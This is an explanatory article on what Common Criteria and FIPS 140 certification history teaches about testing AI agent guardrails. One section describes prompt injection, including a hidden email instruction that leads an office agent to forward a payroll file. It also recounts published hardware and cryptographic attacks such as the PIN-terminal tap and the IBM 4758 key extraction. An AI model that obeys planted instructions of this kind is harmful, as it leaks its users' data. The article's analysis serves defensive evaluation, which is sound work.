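# Lessons from Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certification for testing AI agent guardrails

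## What Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and agent guardrails are

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are schemes for certifying that security products meet a standard. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for many types of product, including firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. FIPS 140 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Government buyers rely on these certificates because they cannot inspect the inside of a product such as a router themselves, and vendors without one may be excluded from entire markets.

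Both schemes have run for decades and have left an unusually full public record of what laboratories tested, what they passed and what went wrong afterwards. That record is now relevant to guardrails for AI agents. An agent is a system in which an AI model plans, uses tools and acts for a user or another system. A guardrail is a control around an agent that detects, blocks or limits harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A company that buys a guardrail, much like an agency that buys a firewall, has to rely on someone else's word that it works.

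### From the Ware Report to Common Criteria

In 1967 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on protecting classified data in time-sharing computers. The military had previously protected such data by locking the whole computer in a vault, but time-sharing let people with different clearances use one machine at once, some of them from distant terminals. The task force's chairman, Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, edited its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), which the government kept confidential until 1975. The report proposed three types of certification. Design certification establishes that the safeguards in the hardware and software work. Installation certification examines the equipment on site, along with the staff and procedures around it. Recertification repeats some of the tests at intervals, after a malfunction,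 and after any change to hardware or software.

The task force also wanted designs certified by a team separate from both the designers and the agency that would use the machine. For sensitive systems, it wanted some penetration attempts to be unannounced. It acknowledged that certification was not yet a fully developed technique and that nobody could verify that a large software system was free of errors.

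The Defense Department first tried to fund its own secure operating systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how those projects ran out of money or users and officials turned in the late 1970s to evaluating commercial products instead. In 1981 the department created a computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), and in August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It sorted products into classes from D (minimal protection) up to A1 (verified design).

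Government staff and government-funded contractors evaluated the products. Vendors paid for development and the centre paid for evaluation (Chokhani, 1992). This kept the evaluators independent of the vendors, but evaluation was slow. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, which often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the commercial state of the art. Lipner's figures show three completed evaluations in 1984 and never more than four a year until 1992. Vendors and evaluators also argued over what the criteria meant. A 1988 entry in their shared online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

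In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own criteria, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Government laboratories handled only the highest levels of ITSEC evaluation. Commercial laboratories did the rest, regulated by government and paid for by the vendor. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic now had to go through two evaluations, and pressure to end this duplication led to Common Criteria. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates its development to 1994, when six governments began merging the American, Canadian and European criteria. By March 2021 the mutual recognition arrangement had 31 members, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

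The merged standard adopted the European model of commercial laboratories, and FIPS 140 works the same way. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares this arrangement with Ware's original proposals and identifies a conflict of interest, because vendors will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. To counter this, a government body licenses the laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificates. It can also withdraw a laboratory's licence, but Murdoch, Bond and Anderson knew of no case where this had happened. The paper also points out that the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria are all design certifications. None of them includes Ware's installation certification, which checks how a product actually runs at a customer's site.

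### One Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

A recent American case shows how the process works. CACI idt sells GoSilent, a portable firewall (the Cube) and a server that manages it. The two communicate through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel across a network that may not be secure. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US certification body, documents the evaluation in its *Validation Report for the CACI idt GoSilent Server and Cube v26.01* (2026).

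The vendor first writes a security target, a document of security claims against which the laboratory will evaluate the product. It also defines the boundary of the target of evaluation, and the laboratory examines nothing outside that boundary. CACI took its claims from a protection profile, which is a standard set of security requirements for one type of product. It used the profile for network devices, with add-on modules for firewalls and VPN gateways. The American scheme requires exact conformance, meaning that the security target must contain all of the profile's requirements and no others.

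Elsewhere, a vendor may instead aim for an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level reflects how deeply the laboratory examined the product. Sun and colleagues stress that a product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure than one with a lower level, because the two may offer quite different security functions.

The vendor then chooses a laboratory, signs a contract and pays the fee. CACI chose Acumen Security in Rockville, Maryland. The laboratory checks the security target for consistency and sets up the product by following the vendor's manual. This should produce the evaluated configuration, which is the exact version and settings the certificate will cover. The laboratory then runs the prescribed tests and searches for vulnerabilities. Patel (2026), who used to do this work at an American laboratory, describes in *SoK* how an evaluator builds deliberately broken certificate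 chains (the linked credentials by which a device proves its identity) and watches the network traffic to see whether the product rejects them for the right reason.

The laboratory records its verdicts in an evaluation technical report and sends it to the certification body. Five people, one from NIAP and four from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, reviewed the GoSilent evaluation and concluded that the testing laboratory's findings were accurate. NIAP issued the certificate on 23 July 2026. The technical report stays confidential, but the public can read the security target, NIAP's validation report and an overview of the test activities. In Canada, a certificate must also always come with a certification report and a security target, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page.

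(The laboratory worked from version 3.1 of the standard, although a new edition came out in 2022. The timetable in atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023) explains why: exact-conformance evaluations may start under the old version until the end of 2026.)

The buyer of a GoSilent Cube learns from its certification only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national authority reviewed the work. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2026) states that it is neither an endorsement by the US government nor a warranty. The Cube accepts Wi-Fi connections and the server can run in a cloud, but the evaluation covered neither, and CACI made no security claims for Wi-Fi. The laboratory did not specifically look for vulnerabilities beyond the "obvious" ones, which the evaluation method defines as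 those an attacker can easily exploit with little understanding of the product, little skill and few resources.

NIAP discloses the exclusions in its report. Public catalogues often list the whole product when the laboratory examined only a part, so Common Criteria (2022) refers readers to the security target for the actual scope of an evaluation. It also advises buyers to check that the threats in the security target match their own, that their site meets the stated assumptions, and that their staff follow the evaluated manual. Patel thinks buyers rarely check whether the boundary leaves out parts they depend on.

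A developer who learns of a vulnerability after certification can repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls outside it. In both cases, according to the standard, the old results may no longer hold. A customer who installs a security patch may therefore be safer but, strictly speaking, no longer running the certified product.

### How FIPS 140 works

FIPS 140 has a narrower subject and a fixed set of requirements, so the vendor has less room to choose its claims. A module can qualify at one of four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and ordinary production-quality components. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and requires operators to authenticate themselves by role. At level 3, the module must identify individual operators and erase its keys when someone opens the case. At level 4, it must detect intrusion from any direction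 and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures. Anderson and Fuloria summarize the level 4 claim as tamper-proof, meaning there is no known way for an opponent to extract the keys.

Validation has two stages. The first tests individual algorithms. The vendor's code processes test inputs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the outputs must match the known correct answers. A certificate from this stage is as narrow as any in Common Criteria. Patel lists the usual mismatches, such as a certificate for the right software library but the wrong key size, for a different processor, or for the code before its latest patch.

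In the second stage, an accredited laboratory tests the whole module against the standard and submits a report to a programme that NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme reviews the report and issues the validation. As of April 2026, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page listed more than 5,000 modules validated since the programme began, over 1,000 of them active. A validation under FIPS 140-3, which has replaced FIPS 140-2, normally stays active for five years. Vendors have a strong reason to seek validation because US federal policy treats data protected with unvalidated cryptography as plain text.

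### Agents, prompt injection and the main kinds of guardrail

Suppose a company gives its employees an office assistant, an agent that can read email and send files. When a supplier emails to ask for the current price list, the assistant finds it in the company's file store and sends it in a reply, without the employee doing anything. But the assistant could just as easily send the payroll spreadsheet.

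Prompt injection is the manipulation of an agent through instructions in user input or in content that the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a temp might ask the agent to ignore company policy and send the payroll file to a private address. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a stranger might send an employee an email that looks like a newsletter but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the payroll file. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the hidden instruction and may follow it. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart.

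The terminology in this field is not settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs.

Companies have several ways to protect the office assistant, and most would use more than one.

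- Input and output classifiers are models that judge text. One reads each incoming email and tries to spot planted instructions before the assistant sees them; another reads outgoing messages and looks for things like salary data. They can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but they make mistakes in both directions. A supplier's perfectly honest "please forward this form to accounts" is also an instruction inside an email, and if the classifier blocks it, that is a false positive.
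- Rules on tool calls apply at the moment the assistant tries to act. For example, ordinary software refuses any attachment addressed outside the company unless the recipient is on an approved list. The wording of the malicious email makes no difference to such a rule. An attacker who controls an approved address gets through, however.
- Permissions limit what the assistant can reach at all. If its account cannot open the payroll folder, no email can talk it into sending the payroll file.
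- Human approval means that the assistant has to ask the employee before it sends a file to an outsider. This works as long as the employee reads the request, which becomes less likely after the fortieth one in a day.
- Isolation separates the risky parts of the job. One copy of the model reads mail from strangers and has no tools, and a second copy, which can send files, receives only a restricted summary such as a sender's name and a category.

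A vendor could seek a certificate for any one of these alone. It might put only the classifier inside the boundary and leave permissions and approval to the customer, much as a Common Criteria security target can assign functions to the "operational environment". Patel says that each such delegation in Common Criteria may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance.

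### Conformance tests and adversarial tests

A conformance test checks whether a product meets the stated requirements of a standard. The tester has a list of checks and knows the right result of each one in advance. Under the current test instructions for network devices (Common Criteria, 2025), the whole evaluation fails if the laboratory cannot complete one activity successfully, apart from rare exceptions that the certification body must approve. Such tests catch real faults. In one of Patel's examples, a security target lists twelve cipher suites (the combinations of algorithms that a device offers for an encrypted connection), but the evaluator tries them one by one and finds nine. In another, a device accepts an outdated protocol that its vendor claimed it would reject.

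Open-ended adversarial testing instead gives testers a harm to cause, and they try whatever they like until they succeed or run out of time. Success proves that the product has a vulnerability, but failure may mean only that these testers did not find one within their budget.

Common Criteria grades its vulnerability analysis by how much expertise, time and equipment the evaluator assumes an attacker has. The GoSilent evaluation was near the bottom of that range. Anderson and Fuloria argue that the Orange Book's higher classes involved rigorous penetration testing, whereas Common Criteria lets the people who write a protection profile emphasize the vendor's development process.

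For the office assistant, a conformance test might check that the approval request appears every time the assistant tries to send a file outside the company. It might also run a thousand known injection emails through the classifier and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their harmful outcome. In an adversarial test, a skilled person would have a week to get the payroll file out by any route. If the classifier caught one email, the tester would reword it and try again. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted against a particular defence.

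A buyer can learn a good deal about rules and permissions from a fixed list of test cases, but much less about classifiers. A firewall that rejects a forged certificate will keep rejecting it, and a rule that blocks attachments to unknown addresses will keep blocking them. But a classifier that stops one phrasing of an attack may let a paraphrase through.

### Four recurring failures

The history of the two schemes contains four failures that come back again and again.

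Checkbox compliance means that a vendor meets the wording of each requirement, but the product still leaves users exposed to the threat the requirement was meant to address. Building to the test means that a vendor designs the product around test cases it knows in advance, so passing them is little evidence of how the product handles other cases. In a vendor-run evaluation, the company seeking the certificate picks and pays the evaluator, or decides what the evaluator will examine. Certification lag is the delay between a change in a product or threat and a certificate that reflects it.

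Anderson and Fuloria describe American standards for high-security locks, which required a lock to resist picking for a set time. The standards did not mention "bumping", in which an intruder inserts a cut-down key and taps it so that the pins jump out of the way. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open by such methods. Anderson and Fuloria write that the vendors had, in effect, written the standards and had tested against threats they could handle fairly easily. The body responsible for one of the standards set up a task force to rewrite the standards only after the weakness had become known.

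## Card terminals evaluated by laboratories that nobody could name

A British case from 2008 shows the risk of letting an industry arrange the evaluation of its own products without any government body checking the result. Three researchers at Cambridge University used a paperclip to defeat a widely used PIN entry device, the shop terminal where customers insert a bank card and type their PIN. The banking industry had called the device "Common Criteria Evaluated", but the researchers could not find out which laboratory had passed it.

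### What the terminals had to protect

British bank cards had a chip to resist counterfeiting, but kept a magnetic strip for older cash machines and for use abroad. During a payment, the chip sent the terminal a copy of the data on the strip, and the terminal sent the customer's PIN to the chip for checking, both unencrypted. Anyone who tapped the wire between card and terminal could therefore copy the strip and use it, with the intercepted PIN, at a cash machine that did not read chips.

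In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) attribute the missing encryption to cost. The payment system allowed encrypted PINs, but British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not handle them, saving perhaps a dollar a card over 70 million accounts. The terminal's casing therefore had to keep eavesdroppers away from the wire.

Two sets of requirements covered this threat. Visa's approval scheme gave manufacturers four alternatives, and a terminal had to meet only one. Either defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or the terminal had to detect a PIN-stealing bug, or inserting such a bug had to take more than ten hours, or inserting it had to cost more than $25,000. (Anderson and Fuloria attribute the $25,000 figure to the Common Criteria protection profile, but it comes from Visa's manual.)

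APACS, the British banks' trade association, wrote the protection profile. The profile's clause on tapping gave no dollar figure, but it required a terminal to resist "any PIN tapping device", either by detecting the device with high probability or by responding automatically to keep the data safe. The sec-certs certificate database lists the profile, as *APACS PIN Entry Device, Version 1.37*, under the official UK scheme from July 2003 to March 2013.

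### A paperclip and a needle

The researchers bought two Ingenico i3300 terminals and two Dione Xtreme terminals online for less than $20 each. Both models had Visa's approval, but only the Ingenico had passed the APACS evaluation.

Opening the case of the Ingenico terminal released a switch that raised the alarm, and a dense sensor mesh filled a whole layer of the circuit board to detect drilling from behind. But the back of the terminal also had a compartment for optional expansion cards, which any user could open, and the circuit board behind it already had holes a millimetre wide. A bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the compartment wall could reach the line that carried the card's data. The attack left no marks on the outside, and the compartment had room for a small recorder that customers would not see.

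The Dione had no such compartment. The researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushed a 4 cm needle into a connector inside. In a shop, a wire could run from the needle to a recorder under the counter.

Either attack took minutes with some practice. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* puts the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds. Each payment produced about a kilobyte of data, so even a small memory could hold thousands of payments. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the researchers repeated the attack in a London shop with the owner's consent and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

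Most of the individual protections worked as intended, and both terminals guarded the banks' and merchants' own secret keys fairly well. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the separate modules of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had explained to the designers how their module fitted into the product's overall security. An evaluator who checked the switch and the mesh separately could have passed both and missed the hole between them.

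A survey of PIN entry devices, apparently carried out mostly in 2005, had already described these kinds of vulnerability and suggested physical countermeasures. The survey acknowledges help from Ingenico engineers.

In the laboratories' defence, the requirements may have been impossible to meet. The researchers also described, but had not built, a thin flexible circuit that a criminal could slip into the card slot. It would sit between the card and the terminal's contacts and transmit the data to a nearby receiver, bypassing every tamper sensor. If that attack works, perhaps no cheap, compact terminal could have met Visa's requirements or those of the protection profile. A strict laboratory would then have had to fail every terminal it evaluated, even though it depended on manufacturers' fees.

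The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) POS PIN Entry Device Security Requirements* (2009) later replaced the dollar thresholds for these attacks with points for factors such as the attacker's time, expertise and equipment. Planting a bug in the body of a terminal had to score at least 25 points, but penetrating the card reader only had to score 16. The document also calls the evaluation of physical security "very much a value judgment", which makes it more important who picks the evaluator.

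### How the industry and GCHQ replied

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft of their paper to Visa, APACS, the two manufacturers (VeriFone by then owned the Dione brand) and GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria certification in the UK. They asked to see the evaluation reports, and asked why these were secret and whether anyone would withdraw the terminals' approvals or the laboratories' licences.

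Visa and Ingenico did not answer the questions, and VeriFone referred the researchers to the other organisations. APACS refused to identify the laboratory that evaluated the Ingenico terminal, so the laboratory never gave its side.

APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and said they had found no vulnerabilities that required further protection. It kept the terminals in service, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It said that known cases of tampering in Britain were "minimal" and that banks had detected them quickly. It also maintained that evaluations had to take place under non-disclosure agreements, and that it knew of no credible evaluation method whose reports were public.

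The claim about criminals did not hold up well. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) reports that a defendant was convicted of £2 million of fraud through tampered terminals, with the potential for another £16 million. Britain lost far more, £169.8 million, to counterfeit cards of all kinds in 2008, so APACS may have been right that most criminals used other methods, but some evidently found tampering worthwhile. In 2006, Shell withdrew chip-and-PIN terminals from its British fuel stations after a fraud of this type and went back to magnetic strips for some months.

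GCHQ contradicted what APACS had said about secrecy. It told the researchers that the international agreement under which countries accept one another's certificates required evaluation reports for certified products to be public. But this rule did not apply to the Ingenico terminal, because no certification body had certified it.

### "Evaluated" and "certified"

Common Criteria is a published standard, and anyone may hire a laboratory to evaluate a product against it. The results of an evaluation alone have no official standing outside the organisation that commissioned it. Certification adds a review by the certification body and a place on the official public list of products.

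The Ingenico terminal had gone through only the first of these. A laboratory licensed for Common Criteria work had examined it and reported to APACS, which issued its own approval. Drimer and colleagues found no PIN entry devices on the official list in February 2008 or in November 2009.

Few shopkeepers or cardholders could have known the difference between an "evaluated" terminal and a "certified" one. The official website listed certified products under the heading "List of Evaluated Products", and changed this to "Certified Product List" only after the researchers had published. GCHQ told the researchers that it objected only if someone falsely called a product "certified", not "evaluated". But in one court case, expert witnesses from the banking industry relied on a terminal having been "certified", and by 2012, according to Murdoch and colleagues, manufacturers were making the same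 claim.

Skipping the certification body removed a laboratory's main reasons to be careful, because no government reviewer would question its report and the public would never see its name.

Under the APACS arrangement, the report went to the trade association whose members wanted the terminals approved. APACS told the researchers that withdrawing a laboratory's licence was a matter for the certification body that had issued it. But APACS would not say which country the laboratory was in, so outsiders could not identify the certification body. As far as the researchers knew, that body had not heard of the evaluation and so had no reason to investigate the laboratory.

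The seller of an agent guardrail could likewise hire a laboratory to test the product against a published standard, keep the report secret and truthfully advertise it as "evaluated" under that standard.

### Why a vendor's choice of laboratory matters

Economists explain certification as a remedy for asymmetric information, where the seller knows more about a product than the buyer. Anderson and Fuloria illustrate this with George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000 each. The other half are "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and buyers cannot tell which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but at that price the owners of reliable cars prefer to keep them. Soon almost all the cars for sale are lemons, and the price falls towards $1,000.

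A trustworthy certificate would let the owner of a reliable car prove its quality and charge the full price. In Akerlof's town, it could raise a car's price by up to $1,000. But it separates reliable cars from lemons only if the owner of a reliable car can get it for less than $1,000 and the owner of a lemon cannot. If a lenient inspector will pass a lemon for $200, every seller buys the certificate and buyers still cannot tell which cars are reliable.

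Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, vendors choose their own laboratories, so they can look for the lenient inspector. Drimer and colleagues point out that the sponsor of a protection profile can shop around in the same way, so this pressure acts on the requirements as well as on the tests. (Conflicts of interest are also an issue for AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents.)

Competition between laboratories then drives standards down, because each has a reason to be slightly less demanding than its rivals. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to British school-leaving exams, where competing companies sell exams and schools enter their pupils for the ones they think easiest. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business as a result. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a laboratory that loses customers has a motive to blame its high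 standards.

The same thing happened between countries in a dispute over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals were insecure and would favour French suppliers. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French then wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain accepted the proposals, although they would make roads somewhat less safe, rather than challenge the evaluation and undermine confidence in the laboratories it had licensed itself.

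Even if no laboratory is lenient, a certificate can attract the wrong applicants, a problem known as adverse selection. Life insurance has the same problem, because people who are ill have more reason to buy it. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the economist Ben Edelman found in 2006 that websites certified by TRUSTe, an industry scheme that vouched for sites as trustworthy, were more than twice as likely as random ones to be malicious. The malicious sites tried to infect visitors with spyware or violated their privacy in some other way. Dishonest operators found it cheaper to buy the seal than to clean up their sites.

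Edelman's ratio applies to website seals, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for firewalls or card terminals, where the applicant has to get a working product through a laboratory evaluation. But the same mechanism applies. The vendor with the weakest product may have the most to gain from a certificate, and only a demanding test makes the certificate harder for that vendor to get than for others.

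The card terminals also created what economists call moral hazard, where people take less care because the losses fall on somebody else. Shops bought terminals from a bank-approved list, but the terminals were meant to protect cardholders. When a customer reported a withdrawal they had not made, the bank often replied that the card and PIN had been used, so the customer must have been careless or dishonest. Murdoch and colleagues write that banks then asked courts and adjudicators to rely on the terminals' certification, yet frequently withheld the evaluation reports. Without those reports, the customer could hardly find an expert to dispute the evaluation.

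Incentives are better where the buyer bears the loss. Anderson and Fuloria contrast the banks with companies that run power stations and other industrial plants. These companies lose production, or worse, if someone sabotages their control systems, so they have a reason to want a strict evaluator. They also know the equipment well enough to ask hard questions about a certificate, and have enough buying power to insist on strictness. With agents, the buyer will probably bear the loss in some cases and not in others. A company suffers the damage itself if its office assistant leaks its price list, but if the assistant leaks customers' medical records, most of the harm falls on the customers, who had no say in which guardrail the company bought.

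### How much the official safeguards help

GCHQ did not dispute that competition could push laboratories to lower their standards, but it argued that the official system was built to prevent this. British laboratories need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and the national accreditation service audits them regularly. A single certification body oversees all the British laboratories and takes part in each evaluation that leads to a certificate. Certification bodies in different countries also assess one another.

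The terminal case is weak evidence against this system, because most of the system was never used. The laboratory was licensed, and presumably accredited, but no certification body reviewed its work and nobody published a report. Drimer and colleagues call GCHQ's confidence inconsistent with their findings, but the Ingenico case does not support so strong a claim. It shows what a licensed laboratory may do without government review, which is, if anything, a reason to have that review.

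Visa's scheme is a better test of one safeguard, the list of approved laboratories. Visa decided which laboratories could carry out its evaluations, and both terminals passed even though, according to the researchers, neither met any of the four alternatives. Restricting vendors to approved laboratories was therefore not enough to catch attacks that used a paperclip or a needle. Without the laboratories' reports, it is hard to say whether they were lenient, unimaginative or faced with an impossible requirement.

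If the evaluations had been published, outsiders could have read what the evaluators tried and asked why nobody put a wire through the open holes. Even proper certification gives outsiders only part of this information, because the laboratory's technical report stays confidential, as it did for GoSilent.

The threat to withdraw a laboratory's licence is the hardest safeguard to judge. In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities were later found in products it had passed. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. Ross Anderson co-wrote both papers, and the later one is fourteen years old, so they are not conclusive evidence of how the authorities behave today.

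It is also unclear what a lack of revocations means. The researchers suspected that authorities were afraid of undermining confidence in the system or driving evaluation work abroad. GCHQ replied that there was no evidence of such a fear. It said withdrawal was a last resort, and that the absence of withdrawals could equally show that quieter measures were working. The tachograph dispute supports the researchers' explanation, at least for that one decision, because the British government let a disputed evaluation stand when a challenge would have been embarrassing for its own scheme. Settling the question more generally would require figures for each laboratory on how often certification bodies send back its reports, order new tests or suspend it.

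Drimer and colleagues proposed a reward for anyone who found and responsibly disclosed a vulnerability in evaluated equipment that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 per vulnerability at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body would pay it, so careless evaluation would cost that body money and give it a reason to discipline a laboratory that kept missing vulnerabilities.

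## Certified parts in insecure systems: the IBM 4758 and Juniper's firewalls

Unlike the British card terminals, IBM's 4758, a security card for bank computers, did reach a government certification body. It passed the most demanding evaluation that FIPS 140 offers, yet in 2001 two Cambridge researchers showed that a single bank employee could extract the secret keys inside it. The certificate was still accurate, because it covered the card's hardware and startup software, and the flaw was in the banking software that ran on top.

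### What the level 4 certificate covered

The 4758 plugs into an ordinary computer and does its cryptography inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Banks used it to protect their cash machine networks. It might hold a PIN derivation key, which a bank uses to calculate a customer's PIN from the account number on the card. A thief with that key could make fake cards and work out the PIN for each one.

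In November 1998 the 4758 became the first product to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the version then in force. The IBM engineers responsible describe the process in Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. The laboratory could try any physical attack it chose. IBM also had to build a mathematical model of the start-up software and prove that its security properties held, which it did with a theorem-proving program. The paperwork came to nearly 1,000 pages.

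The result was very tough hardware. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a sheet with four overlapping conducting patterns surrounds the electronics, and the card erases its keys if someone cuts through it. The card also erases them if it gets too cold or detects radiation, because either can make memory chips retain their contents. As of November 2001, no physical attack on it was known.

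IBM (1998) stated the limits of the evaluation in its published security policy, which divides the card's software into four layers. Layers 0 and 1 start the card and control what it loads, and IBM submitted only these two layers and the hardware for validation. Layer 2 is the operating system and layer 3 is the application, both added after the card leaves the factory. The policy's example of a layer 3 application is the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that banks used to manage their keys. NIST's *Certificate #35* (1998) includes "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1" in the name of the validated module.

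IBM sensibly drew the boundary there so that other developers could build on the card and have a laboratory evaluate only the software they added. NIST's *Certificate #121* (2000) covers one such addition, the operating system. The overall rating fell to level 3, although physical security stayed at level 4, and the certificate still did not mention the CCA.

A bank that read these documents closely could have worked out that its key-management software had no certificate. Anderson and Fuloria, who list the case among certifications with too narrow a scope, write that most of IBM's customers did not know this and that IBM did little to tell them. They offer no survey as evidence, and Anderson worked with the researchers who broke the system. But a buyer could easily have thought the certificate covered the software. An IBM brochure for later models described the CCA as software to "load into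 the FIPS 140-1 certified Coprocessor", which was literally correct but could be read to mean that the CCA was certified too.

### How one employee could extract the keys

IBM designed the CCA so that no one person could learn an important key. When a branch needed a new key, the card at head office generated it in two parts. Two security officers each took one part to the branch and typed it into the card there, which combined the two parts. The CCA exported a key only if it was encrypted under another key that nobody was supposed to know.

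The most valuable keys were for triple DES, a strengthened form of the 1970s cipher DES. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The version of triple DES in the CCA used a key with two 56-bit halves. It encrypted the data with the left half, decrypted the result with the right half, and encrypted it again with the left. Trying every 112-bit key would take 2¹¹² attempts, which is far beyond any computer. But if the two halves are identical, the decryption cancels the first encryption and only a single DES encryption remains. The designers intended this so that new equipment could communicate with old equipment that only had DES.

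Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, found that the CCA did not keep track of which left half belonged with which right half. In outline, a dishonest employee could exploit this in four steps:

1. Ask the card to generate two triple DES keys with identical halves, AA and BB. The card does not reveal them, but each is only as strong as a 56-bit key.
2. Find A by trying all the possible 56-bit keys, and then find B in the same way.
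3. Swap the halves to make a new key, AB. The card treats it as a full-strength 112-bit key, but the employee knows both halves.
4. Have the card export the bank's keys encrypted under AB, and decrypt them at home.

Two searches of 2⁵⁶ keys each total 2⁵⁷ keys, compared with 2¹¹² for a single search. This reduces the work by a factor of 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion.

Even 2⁵⁷ attempts were too many for a home computer in 2001, so Bond reduced the number further. The employee could have the card generate 2¹⁶ (65,536) keys and encrypt the same test message under each. At home, the employee could compare each trial encryption with all 65,536 results at once. The employee needed to find only two of the keys, which took about 2⁴¹ attempts.

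Bond's attack was theoretical, and bank procedures would have made it risky. It required three sessions of unauthorised access to the card, with a week to a month of computing between them. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond redesigned the attack and carried it out on a real 4758 in a simulated banking environment. They generated keys that differed by known amounts, so finding any one of them revealed the rest. A thief could now give the card all its commands in one session and do the computing afterwards.

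They also replaced the home computer with a $995 circuit board that tested 33 million keys per second. The board would have needed about 35 years on average to find one particular DES key, but it had an even chance of finding one within 25.4 hours when it searched for 16,384 keys at once.

The practical attack also took two searches, first for an ordinary data key and then for one of the keys that protect exports, rather than one for each half. Export keys can encrypt only other keys, so the thief needed the data key to use as the test message. Clayton and Bond ran the whole attack twice in 2001, and the two searches together took 27 hours the first time and 32 hours the second. According to the University of Cambridge, the thief also needed about 20 minutes alone with the card and permission to combine key parts.

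IBM warned its customers in November 2001 and released a corrected version of the CCA the following February. While investigating, it discovered that the thief did not need to swap the halves. The CCA's specification prohibited exporting a full-strength key under a key with identical halves, but a separate programming mistake allowed it. In *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*, Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005) showed that newly added commands exposed secret keys and PINs again.

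Even if the CCA had been inside the boundary, a laboratory might have missed these flaws and certified it anyway. At level 4, IBM would have had to state the CCA's security rules formally and prove that the software obeyed them. Trying to prove that no employee acting alone could obtain a key might well have exposed the problem with the halves. But each command did roughly what IBM intended when used by itself, and the danger came from using the commands in a particular order. Clayton and Bond doubted that existing analysis methods could find attacks that combined mistakes in a specification with mistakes in the code.

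### Juniper's two random number generators

In the Juniper case, the faulty software was part of the certified product. Juniper Networks sold firewalls that also ran VPNs, using an operating system called ScreenOS. On 17 December 2015 the company announced it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections. It gave few details, so Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

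A VPN device uses random numbers to make its encryption keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. ScreenOS contained two random number generators. Juniper had FIPS certification for one of them, X9.31. The other, Dual EC, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and NIST had made it a standard in 2006. From ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, Dual EC supplied starting values to X9.31, which was then supposed to produce the numbers that the rest of the device used.

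Dual EC had a known weakness. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. If the generator's secret internal value is s, its output is most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, and its next internal value is the x-coordinate of sP. Whoever chose Q may know a number d such that P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

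d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the attacker the generator's next internal value, from which they can compute every number that follows. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so the attacker had only 65,536 possibilities to try for the other two. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft had described the attack in 2007.

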